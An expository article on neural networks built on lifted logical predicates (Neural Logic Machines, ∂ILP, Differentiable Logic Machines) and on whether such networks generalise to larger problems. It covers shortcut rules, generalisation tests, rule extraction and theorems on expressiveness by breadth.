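# Lifted logical predicates and neural network generalisation to unseen problem sizes

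## What systematic generalisation means and how it can be tested

Systematic generalisation is the ability to solve new problems by recombining known parts according to general rules. People do this all the time. For example, someone who has learned a card game with three friends can play it with five. Neural networks do it less reliably. A network is a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained network usually works on problems much like those examples. If the examples were small logic puzzles, what must the network have learned to solve a larger puzzle with the same rules?

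To solve puzzles larger than those it was trained on, a network needs to learn the puzzle's rule in a form that does not depend on the number of cells. Stored answers and patterns that hold only at the small size will not help. Some researchers therefore give the network logical relations between the objects in a problem ("this digit already appears in this row") instead of the raw grid, and design it to apply one small computation to all objects alike. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known network of this kind in *Neural Logic Machines*. They write that after training on small tasks it "can recover lifted rules" and handle large ones. Evaluating that claim requires a few terms from logic.

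### Relations and rules in a small family

As an example, a family of four consists of Ada, her children Ben and Dan, and Ben's daughter Cleo. A predicate is a property of an object, or a relation between objects, that is true or false. Its arity is the number of objects it takes. Female(x) has arity one. Parent(x, y), meaning that x is a parent of y, has arity two, and Introduced(x, y, z) has arity three.

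Applying Parent to every ordered pair of different people gives a table of 4 × 3 = 12 truth values, three of them true. This table is the predicate's grounding. It grows quickly, to 380 entries for 20 people and 9,900 for 100. A three-place predicate over 100 people has 970,200 entries. Dong and colleagues fill such tables with numbers between 0 and 1, which can be read as probabilities.

Quantifiers are the phrases "there exists" and "for all". Cleo has a parent if there exists someone x for whom Parent(x, Cleo) is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the entries for Ada, Ben and Dan are 0, 1 and 0. The answer is their maximum, 1. For Ada, all three entries are 0, so the maximum is 0 and she has no parent in the family. "For all" takes the minimum instead.

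A lifted rule uses variables in place of particular objects:

Grandparent(x, z) ← ∃y (Parent(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, z))

In words, x is a grandparent of z if there is a y such that x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z. By this rule, Ada is a grandparent of Cleo through Ben. The rule contains no names and no family size, so it applies unchanged to a family of a thousand. Applying it requires considering three people together, although the parent and grandparent relations each involve only two.

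### Right answers from the wrong rule

A network can get every small problem right without having learned anything like a lifted rule. Define the founder of a family tree as the person who is an ancestor of everyone else, and suppose that all training trees have 20 people descended from a single founder. The lifted rule is "x is the founder if, for all other y, x is an ancestor of y". But a network that adds up table entries could instead learn the rule "x is the founder if x has at least 19 descendants". In a tree of 20 people, the founder has exactly 19 descendants and nobody else has more than 18. The counting rule therefore gives the correct answer for every person in every such tree, so testing the network on new 20-person trees cannot show that it learned the wrong rule.

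Now give both rules a tree of 100 people in which each person has one child, a single line of descent. The founder has 99 descendants, the founder's child 98, and so on down. The counting rule labels the first 81 people as founders and is wrong about 80 of them. A different tree of 100 people hides the error completely. If the founder has nine children and each of them has ten, no child has more than ten descendants, and the counting rule is again right about everyone. So even a test on larger problems can miss a shortcut, depending on how the tester draws the larger problems. (A network that takes a minimum over people has no count to put a threshold on, which is much of the appeal of building quantifiers in.)

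Trained networks do pick up shortcuts like the one in the invented founder example. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. A two-layer model got almost every new graph of this kind entirely right. It got almost none right when the 20 nodes formed two separate chains of ten or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is linked to every other).

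The shortcut is to answer "connected" when both nodes have many edges. In a sparse random graph this is usually right, because well-connected nodes mostly belong to one big cluster. In a graph made of two separate cliques, every node has nine edges, so the edge counts are the same for a pair inside one clique as for a pair split across the two. Restricting the training graphs to those with short enough paths fixed the problem, while adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not.

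That experiment kept size fixed, but accuracy can drop just as clearly when size changes. Dong and colleagues trained a memory network, an older design that stores facts in a list and queries it repeatedly, on families of 20 and had it decide whether each person has a father. It was right 99.9% of the time on new families of 20 and 59.8% of the time on families of 100. Whether a drop shows up also depends on how accuracy is scored. On the grandparent relation, the same network's plain accuracy rose slightly with size, from 96.5% to 97.7%, while accuracy averaged over the true and false classes fell from 84.7% to 63.7%. This is probably because very few pairs in a large family are grandparent and grandchild, so a network that nearly always answers "no" has high plain accuracy.

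### The systematicity dispute

The argument over whether neural networks can learn rules is much older than these experiments. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks do not explain it.

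*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the argument in terms of relations. A symbolic system stores "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), a three-place relation. Any system that can build this expression already has the parts to build I(b, c, a), "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". It can also infer "there exists an x such that I(x, b, c)", meaning that someone introduced Bill to Claire, by a rule that depends only on the form of the expression. A neural network can instead represent the whole sentence as a single pattern of activity, with no separate patterns for Ann, Bill or the relation of introducing. Nothing in its design then guarantees that it can represent the related sentences or make the inference.

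Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could *behave* systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, and is probably the simplest way to do so. But it does not explain why every speaker should have all four sentences and none should have just three. One can therefore want a network both to behave correctly on new cases and to be built in a way that explains why it does. Symbolic systems provide this explanation by default, because a grammar needs an extra clause to exclude bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas judge that neural networks have so far provided it only through strong constraints on their architecture.

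Networks built on lifted predicates are designed to impose constraints of this kind. Their defenders therefore rely heavily on the architecture when arguing that they generalise, and that argument needs to be assessed separately from any test score.

Measuring the behaviour raised its own difficulty. Several researchers answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with networks that processed sentences absent from the training set, and Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, examined how new those sentences really were. He distinguished three grades, and took them up again in a 1994 article that later work often cites:

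- Weak systematicity: the network handles new sentences, but every word in them has already occurred in training in every grammatical position open to it.
- Quasi-systematicity: the network also handles sentences inside sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", provided that each embedded word has occurred in the same position in some simple training sentence.
- Strong systematicity: the network handles a word in a position where that word never occurred in training.

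Hadley illustrates the strong grade with a child at the zoo whose mother points out an otter. Soon afterwards the child says that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

Hadley's check on an experiment by Mark St. John and James McClelland shows how easy a random held-out test can be. Their small language had 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 and assigned the right meaning to 97% of the remaining 250. Each of the ten nouns fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would be missing from that position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held out, which is almost impossible under random selection. If the selection was random, as Hadley assumes, the test could show only weak systematicity. The same reasoning applies to a test on new family trees from the same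 generator, because nearly every ingredient of the test has appeared in training.

Hadley's grades leave out length. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality decomposed*, gave it a test of its own. They split compositional ability into five parts:

- recombining parts that never occurred together in training (systematicity);
- handling inputs longer than any in training (productivity);
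- treating synonyms alike (substitutivity);
- working out smaller parts before the larger whole (localism);
- preferring a rule to its exceptions during learning (overgeneralisation).

"Compositionality Decomposed" (Hupkes et al., 2020) tests neural networks on an artificial language of string commands, in which "repeat A B C" means A B C A B C. A Transformer got 92% of ordinary held-out commands right. Its accuracy was 72% on commands containing any of four pairs of functions that never occurred together in training. When it was trained on commands with up to eight functions and tested on commands with nine or more, its accuracy was 50%.

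The fall to 72% is more surprising than the length result, because the task looks impossible without recombination. Hupkes and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the model learned common pairs of functions as single units, which works well until a pair is missing from the training data. They also checked whether the length result arose simply because long commands are harder. At equal lengths, the Transformer scored higher when its training had included long commands, so the lack of long commands in training accounts for part of the drop. The models were small and their settings untuned, and Hupkes and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whole architectures, but the distinction between the tests applies beyond these models.

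*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports similar evidence from natural language, where deep networks capture subtle grammatical patterns in novel forms but show no convincing signs of rule-based composition. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four tests from the five-part scheme to a family of quantum and neural language models. It does not measure the fifth, localism, because the models are local by construction.

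### Six tests for relational problems

When the input consists of objects and relations, "the network generalises" can mean at least six things:

- New instances of the same size: train on families of 20, test on other families of 20.
- More objects: train on families of 20, test on families of 100.
- A larger value set: train on colouring maps with three colours, test with five.
- Greater inference depth: train on ancestors up to four generations back, test on ancestors ten generations back.
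- New combinations of known relations: train on "mother's brother" and "father's sister", test on "mother's sister".
- New predicates or arities: train on Parent and Female, then add Married(x, y) or the three-place Introduced(x, y, z).

The counting rule for founders shows why success on new instances of the same size does not carry over to more objects. Handling more objects also does not imply handling more values. A map-colouring network with one output for each of three colours can accept any number of regions but has no output for a fourth colour. In puzzles, both numbers often change together. A 9×9 Sudoku, for example, has more cells and more digits than a 4×4 one. The designer can choose to represent the digits as objects too, which makes the larger set of values another case of more objects.

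Inference depth varies separately from both. Deciding whether a person has a parent takes one step in a family of any size. Deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph can take nearly as many steps as there are nodes, if the graph is a long chain. For their simplified Transformer, Ye and colleagues prove that L layers suffice for every graph whose longest shortest path has at most 3^L edges, so two layers can handle up to nine. They also prove that, with non-negative weights, the model fails on some graph with a path one edge longer. A large graph with short paths can therefore be easier than a small graph with long ones. A network may pass a test with many more objects because the larger problems need no deeper inference than the smaller ones.

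A problem can become deeper just by repeating the same step. Tracing an ancestor back ten generations means going from child to parent ten times, so a network that has learned this step passes the test without combining different relations in a new way. A new combination of known relations still uses inputs with trained weights, but a new predicate has none. A three-place relation does not fit into a network whose tables cover at most pairs of objects.

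Goodale and Mascarenhas found a similar barrier in a model that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Its vocabulary is fixed, so no symbol can be added after training. The model, a Transformer, works out the meanings of invented words from a few examples, and its training included words meaning "repeat this n times" for n from 2 to 8. It could not learn a word meaning "repeat nine times", or one meaning "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle those either, although its training included shorter and longer rules. They also generated 100 new test strings in the grammar that Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation. The model was right under every assignment of words to colours for 51 of the strings, and under none for 25. A good score on a test therefore shows, at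 most, that a model succeeds over the range sampled, and sometimes the model still fails on cases within that range.

### Definitions in 2026

*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, September 2026) broadens the definition of systematic generalisation beyond length and size to combining learned actions or skills to solve novel problems. It criticises three simplifications in existing tasks. Some tasks use parts that barely interact, so the result of combining them can be worked out from each part separately. Others treat greater length as the main sign of novelty. Still others state in the input which actions to perform and in what order, so the network doesn't have to find the plan it carries out.

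In TranSGrid, a task designed by Qi and colleagues, a Transformer receives two 6×6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a 2×2 block, that turns one board into the other. They trained seven models on 30 million instances with reference solutions of one to nine moves. The largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out set, 55.3% of a set built to include sequences whose moves cancel or conceal one another, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that second set.

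The 15.8% figure combines the effect of solution length with another difficulty, because about three quarters of the reference solutions in the hardest third take ten moves or more, longer than any in training. The 54.3% figure for solutions of five to eight moves is a cleaner measure because it involves no extrapolation in length.

Two variants of the task help to locate the cause. When moves were confined to separate parts of the board, the largest model's score recovered to 78.4%. Giving the model every move except the last raised its score only to 65.3%, and it came close to the ordinary held-out level only when one correct answer among eight candidates counted as a success. The evidence that interactions between moves contribute to the difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence that finding the plan does.

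Qi and colleagues conclude that success on longer problems is neither necessary nor sufficient for systematic generalisation. The first claim is a point about definitions, since a new combination of ordinary length can also be systematic. The experiments address the second claim and show that testing length alone would miss a large failure. They don't directly test generalisation to more objects, because every board is 6×6. Their Transformers read the boards directly, without precomputed relations. Of the six tests, TranSGrid mostly covers combinations of known operations at a fixed size.

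Whether explicit relations would do better needs further research, according to a November 2026 review of neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with symbolic logic. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that explicit rules, relations and reusable components help a system with unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. They cite the Neural Logic Machine as an encouraging result in structured settings, alongside work that went from shorter to longer additions and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They write that research should test when such structure helps and how far the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge remaining valid in the new setting. The review grew out of a workshop discussion and does not try to be exhaustive, so it is better evidence of what specialists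 regard as open than of what the answer will be.

Marra and colleagues also describe how a system can satisfy a logical rule without capturing its meaning. If a network receives three images of digits and the only other information is that the first two digits must add up to the third, it can satisfy the rule every time by reading every image as zero, since 0 + 0 = 0. This kind of shortcut arises when the network has to produce its own symbols from raw data. A network that receives correct predicates as input avoids it, but someone has to supply them, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such symbolic input may not be easy to get in fields such as health care.

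## Why a network built on lifted predicates runs at any size

A Neural Logic Machine takes tables of truth values as input and computes new tables from them, layer by layer, until the final table gives the answer. Its weights are tied to relations rather than to individual objects, so adding objects makes the tables bigger but adds no weights. A network trained on families of 20 people can therefore run unchanged on a family of 100.

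### Tables with one axis per argument

Dong and colleagues store each predicate as a tensor, an array of numbers with one axis for each argument. With m objects, a property is a list of m numbers, a relation between two different objects is a table of m(m − 1) numbers, and a relation among three different objects is a block of m(m − 1)(m − 2) numbers. A fact that relates an object to itself is stored as a property instead. A predicate with no arguments, such as "some block is red", is a single number.

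Each layer holds several predicates of every arity up to a maximum, called the network's breadth. The number of layers is its depth. A typical network in Dong and colleagues' experiments has breadth 3, depth 4 and eight predicates of each arity per layer. Training determines what the predicates mean, and a person who inspects them may or may not recognise a relation such as "x and y are siblings".

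### Inside one layer

Rules often mix arities. "x is clear if nothing is on x", for example, uses a relation between pairs to define a property. Three fixed operations, none of which has any weights, bring the tables to a common shape:

- Expand adds an argument that makes no difference. The property Moveable(x) becomes a table over pairs (x, y) in which every y has the same entry.
- Reduce removes the last argument by taking the maximum and the minimum over objects, one for each quantifier, so each predicate yields two new ones.
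- Permute adds copies of each table with the arguments in every other order. On(x, y) arrives together with On(y, x), and a three-place relation arrives in six orders.

Write T(r, i) for the stacked tables of arity r after layer i, with layer 0 standing for the input. Each layer then computes

J(r, i) = Concat( Expand T(r − 1, i − 1), T(r, i − 1), Reduce T(r + 1, i − 1) )

T(r, i) = σ( W(r, i) · Permute J(r, i) + b(r, i) )

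The first equation puts three sets of tables side by side: those of the next lower arity, the same arity and the next higher arity. In the second, W is a grid of weights, b is a list of constants (the biases), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The design allows a small network with more layers in place of this single weighted sum, but Dong and colleagues did not use one in their experiments. A single weighted sum can express "and", "or" and "not", but expressing "exactly one of these two is true" takes two layers.

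The second equation applies to one tuple of objects at a time. For the pair (Ada, Ben), it multiplies the numbers recorded for Ada and Ben by the weights in W, and it uses the same weights for the pair (Dan, Cleo). Sharing the weights serves the same purpose as using variables in a logical rule.

A network of breadth 3 can learn the grandparent rule in two layers. In the first layer, Expand copies Parent into a three-place table and Permute supplies it with its arguments in every order. The weighted sum for each triple therefore includes both Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z), and the network can learn to compute their logical AND from it. In the second layer, Reduce takes the maximum over y, which gives Grandparent(x, z). A network of breadth 2 cannot do this because it has no table with an entry for each triple of people.

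### Clear and Moveable, with three blocks and with five

The blocks world is a toy problem in which blocks stand on the ground or on one another, and the task is to rearrange them one at a time. Two of the rules that Dong and colleagues use as examples are

Clear(x) ← ∀y ¬On(y, x)

Moveable(x) ← ¬IsGround(x) ∧ Clear(x)

A block is clear if nothing is on it, and an object is moveable if it is clear and is not the ground. The following weights, set by hand to keep the arithmetic easy, compute both rules in three layers:

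- Layer 1, pairs: Under(x, y) = σ(20 × On(y, x) − 10). This is On with its arguments swapped, which Permute makes available. The swap matters because Reduce can remove only the last argument.
- Layer 1, single objects: NotGround(x) = σ(10 − 20 × IsGround(x)).
- Layer 2: Clear(x) = σ(10 − 20 × the maximum of Under(x, y) over y). Another unit copies NotGround forward.
- Layer 3: Moveable(x) = σ(20 × Clear(x) + 20 × NotGround(x) − 30), which is close to 1 only if both inputs are.

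Since σ(10) is about 0.99995 and σ(−10) is about 0.00005, every value rounds to 0 or 1. In an example world, block A stands on B, and B and C stand on the ground, which makes four objects including the ground.

| x | On(y, x) for the other three objects | Maximum | Clear(x) | Moveable(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

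In a problem with five blocks, A might be on B, B on C and C on the ground, while D is on E and E is on the ground.

| x | On(y, x) for the other five objects | Maximum | Clear(x) | Moveable(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

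The pair table has grown from 12 entries to 30, and each maximum now runs over five numbers instead of three. The weights are the same 20s, 10s and 30 as before.

(In any world with at least one block, something stands on the ground, so the ground is never clear. A trained network could therefore ignore IsGround altogether and still be right about every object.)

### Counting the weights

The number of weights depends on how many predicates a layer has. With breadth 3 and eight predicates of each arity, the group that computes relations between pairs receives 8 expanded properties, 8 relations from the previous layer and 16 reduced three-place relations (8 maxima and 8 minima). Permute doubles these 32 inputs to 64. With 8 outputs, the group has 64 × 8 = 512 weights and 8 biases, or 520 parameters. It applies the same parameters to 12 pairs when there are 4 objects and to 2,450 pairs when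 there are 50. The groups for arity zero, one and three have 200, 264 and 776 parameters, so the whole layer has 1,760.

By contrast, the most common way to feed a puzzle to a neural network is a one-hot encoding, which has a separate input for each combination of cell and digit. The input is 1 if the cell holds that digit and 0 otherwise. A 9×9 Sudoku has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, so it needs 729 inputs, and in a fully connected layer each input has its own weight to every unit. A 16×16 Sudoku needs 256 × 16 = 4,096 inputs, so a network built for 9×9 puzzles has no weights for 3,367 of them. Its existing weights would not help much either, because nothing ties the weight for "a 3 in the top left cell" to the weight for "a 7 in the bottom right cell". A fully connected network has to learn from examples that all digits and all rows obey the same constraint.

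### Why running is not the same as being right

The shared weights ensure that a Neural Logic Machine produces an answer for any number of objects and that the answer does not depend on the objects' names. Relabelling the blocks reorders the rows and columns of every table, and it reorders the outputs in the same way.

A network's decisions can still depend on objects' names if the input predicates encode them. In the version of the blocks world that Dong and colleagues used for their experiments, the supplied relations include SmallerID(x, y), which is true if x has a lower identification number than y. A network could base a decision on that order.

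Ignoring names also has a drawback, because two blocks with exactly the same relations to everything else always get the same score. Where the network has to choose a move, Dong and colleagues add a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so equal scores become equal probabilities.

None of this makes the answers correct. Suppose that training on worlds of three blocks produces the rule

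Above(x, y) ← On(x, y) ∨ ∃z (On(x, z) ∧ On(z, y))

This rule puts x above y if x is on y, or on something that is on y. With three blocks it is always right, because the top of the tallest possible tower is only two steps above the bottom. In a tower of five it fails for the top and bottom blocks, which are four steps apart. The rule is lifted, contains no names and runs on any number of blocks, but it gives wrong answers for any tower of more than three.

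Trained networks of a related type show the same gap. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's state from its neighbours' states, using shared weights, so it too accepts graphs of any size. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) examines a widely used version that adds up the neighbours' messages. A rule is sound for such a network if the network derives everything the rule derives, on every possible dataset. After standard training, the networks in the experiments provably had no sound rules, even when the training data followed rules perfectly. These networks lack the built-in maxima and minima over objects that Neural Logic Machines have, so the finding does not carry over to Neural Logic Machines. It does show that a network can run on every graph without having learned a sound rule.

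### The cost of more objects

A network built on lifted predicates can run on a problem of any size that fits in memory. The computation in a Neural Logic Machine grows as O(m^B · D · C²), for m objects, breadth B, depth D and C predicates of each arity per layer. The largest tables have about m^B entries. At each entry, each of the D layers combines a number of inputs proportional to C into C outputs, which accounts for C². Doubling the number of objects therefore multiplies the computation by about eight with breadth 3 and about sixteen with breadth 4. The formula treats the breadth as a small constant and leaves out the copies made by Permute, which number 6 for triples and 24 for groups of four.

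Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, measured the memory that a Neural Logic Machine used on the grandparent task, which needs breadth 3. The network used 24 megabytes for 10 people, 820 for 50 and 6,093 for 100, and ran out of memory at 130. Doubling the number of people from 50 to 100 multiplied memory use by 7.4, close to the factor of eight that the formula predicts. On a task with breadth 4, deciding whether a node has exactly two outgoing edges, it used 4,342 megabytes for 15 nodes and ran out of memory at 20. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the number of objects below about 1,000, which excludes most large databases of facts.

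### Weighting whole rules: ∂ILP

In a Neural Logic Machine, the learned rules exist only as weights. An earlier system, ∂ILP, starts from written rules and learns which of them to use. It comes from inductive logic programming, a symbolic approach that searches for if-then rules that yield every positive example and no negative one. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) replaced this search with the gradual weight adjustment used to train neural networks.

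The paper illustrates the representation with four objects and the facts p(a, b), p(b, c) and p(c, d), which can be read as one-way roads. The system has to learn q(x, y), meaning that some route leads from x to y. A person first supplies two templates. Each template sets how many extra variables a rule may use and whether the rule may refer to predicates still being learned, such as q. The program then writes out every two-condition rule that fits. The template without extra variables yields 8 candidate rules, and the one with an extra variable and access to q yields 58. A definition of q takes one rule from each template, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions, each with its own weight.

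A softmax turns the 464 weights into probabilities. In every inference step, ∂ILP applies all 464 definitions to the current truth values, multiplying for "and" and taking the maximum for "there exists", and averages the results according to those probabilities. It merges new conclusions with old ones by the formula a + b − ab, which keeps values between 0 and 1. After three steps, training compares the outcome with the examples and shifts probability towards the definitions that did well. The correct one is

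q(x, y) ← p(x, y)

q(x, y) ← ∃z (p(x, z) ∧ q(z, y))

Evans and Grefenstette extract a readable program by keeping every rule whose probability exceeds 0.1. When the data has no errors, a successful run puts all the probability on one definition, so only that definition passes the threshold.

The second rule above is recursive, since q appears in its own definition. ∂ILP can handle this because it uses the same weights in every step. For a longer road, one can run more steps, or run the extracted program until it derives no new facts. A Neural Logic Machine has separate weights for each layer, so it has no trained layer to add when a problem needs another step.

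Writing out every candidate takes a lot of memory. By Evans and Grefenstette's formula, one part of the calculation in the road example stores about 184,000 numbers for 4 objects and 348 million for 50, which is roughly 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For this reason they allow no predicates of arity three or more. They also regard the need for templates as the key weakness of existing systems, including their own. A person who picks the right template has already solved part of the problem. They tried generating the templates automatically, but this took a large cluster of machines.

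Evans and Grefenstette argue that their system is "doomed to generalise" because every candidate rule contains only variables, which leaves it no way to memorise individual cases. They conclude that one can train many times, keep the run with the lowest error on the training examples, and trust it on larger ones.

This argument has a gap, which appears in one of their own tasks. In the Buzz task, the system learns which numbers are divisible by five from the numbers 0 to 9, of which 0 and 5 are positive examples. The intended program is "x is zero, or x is five more than a number already in the set". A rival program, "x is zero, or x is five more than zero", also contains no names of particular numbers, because "is zero" is a supplied predicate. It fits the same kind of template and agrees with all ten training examples, but it wrongly excludes 10. Low training error cannot separate the two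 programs, so ruling out memorisation does not rule out a general rule that is false beyond the training range. The companion task, divisibility by three, happens to avoid the problem because its training numbers run from 0 to 6, and the positive example 6 contradicts "three more than zero".

### Weighting predicates: Differentiable Logic Machines

Zimmer and colleagues combine the two designs. Their Differentiable Logic Machine keeps the layers of the Neural Logic Machine, with Expand, Reduce and Permute, but replaces the free weighted sum with a unit that can become a single logical formula. A typical unit computes

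P = (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …) × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the available predicates, and the weights in each bracket come from a softmax and add up to 1. Each bracket is a soft choice of one predicate, and the product is a soft "and". If all the weight in the first bracket moves to "x is covered" and all the weight in the second to "x stands on something", the unit computes exactly "x is covered and stands on something". Half of the units compute "or" instead, using the formula a + b − ab for the two brackets. In half of the units of each kind, the first bracket chooses among negated predicates. The constants "true" and "false" are available too, so that a unit can pass a predicate on unchanged.

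Choosing predicates one at a time needs far fewer weights than listing combinations. With 64 predicates to choose from, a unit with two brackets needs 128 weights, while giving a weight to every pair, in the manner of ∂ILP, would take 2,016. The designer doesn't have to write templates for particular rules, but still fixes the depth, the breadth and the number of units.

Zimmer and colleagues extract a program by keeping only the predicate with the largest weight in each bracket. This preserves the network's behaviour only if the weights are already concentrated. Suppose a bracket gives 0.4 to one predicate and 0.3 to each of two others. If the first is false and the other two are true, the soft value is 0.6, which rounds to true, while the extracted predicate is false. To concentrate the weights, they lower the softmax temperature during training, which makes the softmax favour the largest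 score more sharply, and add random noise that fades over time. Across the family and graph tasks, the share of training runs that ended in perfect explicit rules rose from 58% without noise to 95% with the full procedure.

For the grandparent task the extracted program, after Zimmer and colleagues removed redundant parts, was

Child(a, b) ← Son(a, b) ∨ Daughter(a, b)

Link(a, b, c) ← Child(c, a) ∧ Child(b, c)

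Grandparent(a, b) ← ∃c Link(a, b, c)

In their notation, Son(a, b) means that b is a son of a, and Grandparent(a, b) means that b is a grandparent of a. So b is a grandparent of a if b has a child c and c has a child a.

Rule extraction remains an open problem for the wider family of such systems. *GLIDR* (2025) describes a system that learns graph-shaped rules and compares several ways of turning its soft weights into written rules, none of which worked best in all cases. It also notes that when a method scores conclusions by counting paths, the rules extracted from it can misrepresent the trained model. *ANDRE* (2026) continues the move away from templates with a system that softly selects, negates or leaves out each predicate in the body of a rule.

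### What explicit rules add

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish a network's accuracy by reading its rules, so they estimate it from random tests. They ran one trained blocks-world network on 100,000 random instances and found no failures. Like any test on new instances from the same generator, this test gives no direct evidence about larger worlds or unusual arrangements.

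A written rule can be checked differently, by reasoning about what it derives. The extracted grandparent program matches the ordinary definition of a grandparent, so it is right for a family of any size, provided that the tables of sons and daughters are complete. A short induction shows that the intended program for the Buzz task is also right at any size, because zero is divisible by five, adding five to a number divisible by five gives the next one, and the program derives nothing else. A reader can see from the rival program's rules that it will stop after 5.

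Reading the rules can also expose an error that a test on larger problems misses. Zimmer and colleagues print the program that their system extracted for HasFather, the task of deciding whether a person has a father in the family tree. It passes through eight intermediate predicates. Its first steps are "has a father and a mother", "has a father or a mother" and "has a mother", and later steps combine them. Simplified, the combination is

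("has a father or a mother") and ("has a mother")

which is the same as "has a mother". The system had learned the wrong parent. Yet it scored 100% on families of 20 and on families of 100. The likely reason is that the program that generates the families gives each person either both parents or neither, so the two properties always coincide. If so, no test on families from that generator could reveal the mistake, however large the families. In a real family record with an unknown father, the rule would give the wrong answer.

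This is the strongest practical argument for explicit rules, but it also shows their limits. The HasFather program is fully readable and still wrong. Someone has to compare it with the predicate's intended meaning, which is easy for HasFather but hard for a task whose correct rule nobody knows. This check covers the extracted program, so its result applies to the original network only if the two behave alike.

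Extracted programs also take less computation to run than the full network, because they need only the predicates that the final answer depends on. People can reuse them in new tasks as well. While learning divisibility by three, ∂ILP invented the relations "two more than" and "three more than", which Evans and Grefenstette then supplied as given relations for the Buzz task. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) similarly uses rules from earlier tasks as components in later ones.

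Such programs are difficult to get for harder problems. Zimmer and colleagues could not extract a working policy for the full blocks world when the system learned by trial and error, with training that moved from small worlds to larger ones. They report that if the soft choices harden into explicit rules early, the rules probably fit only small worlds and barely change afterwards, but if the choices stay soft until the end, the network solves the larger worlds and no longer settles into a readable program. They did get a good explicit policy by training a stack of four networks, with eight layers each, to imitate a teacher that could already solve the task.

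## What has been proved about correctness on larger problems

Most trained Neural Logic Machines never become readable programs, so nobody can prove them correct by reading their rules. Theorists have therefore studied whole families of networks, each made up of all networks with the same breadth, depth and number of predicates per layer, whatever their weights. To support the claim about larger problems, a proof must show that the family contains a network that is correct at every size, and that fitting the small training problems leads to such a network rather than one that agrees with it only on small problems. There are good theorems about what the families contain, but those about what training finds need assumptions that ordinary training does not meet.

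### Breadth and the number of variables

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*, compare Neural Logic Machines with first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", extended with counting phrases such as "there are at least three". (Jiayuan Mao is also an author of the original Neural Logic Machine paper.) They classify formulas by how many different variables they use. A formula can reuse a variable once it no longer needs the old value, so "a path of three steps starts at x" takes only two:

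∃y (Edge(x, y) ∧ ∃x (Edge(y, x) ∧ ∃y Edge(x, y)))

The grandparent rule takes three, because x and z both stay in use while the formula looks for y.

They proved that networks of breadth B can compute every formula with B variables, given enough layers. Pablo Barceló and colleagues had proved this for two variables in 2020. Some of these formulas cannot be computed by any network of breadth B − 1, however many layers it has. Each increase in breadth therefore lets networks compute new functions, even when the inputs and outputs involve only relations between pairs of objects.

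A network of breadth 2 must give the same answer to "is there a triangle?" for a hexagon and for a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours and three non-neighbours. The network starts with the same values at every node in both graphs, so every node receives the same information in every layer. A network of breadth 3 has an entry for each triple of nodes and can check whether all three edges are present.

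The match with counting holds for networks that sum values over objects. Dong and colleagues' networks take maxima and minima instead, and a maximum is the same whether one object meets a condition or two do. These networks can still count by using more variables. For example, they can express "x has exactly two outgoing edges" as "x points to two different nodes y and z, and to no third node w". This uses four variables, while a counting formula needs two, which explains why Zimmer and colleagues needed breadth 4 for that task.

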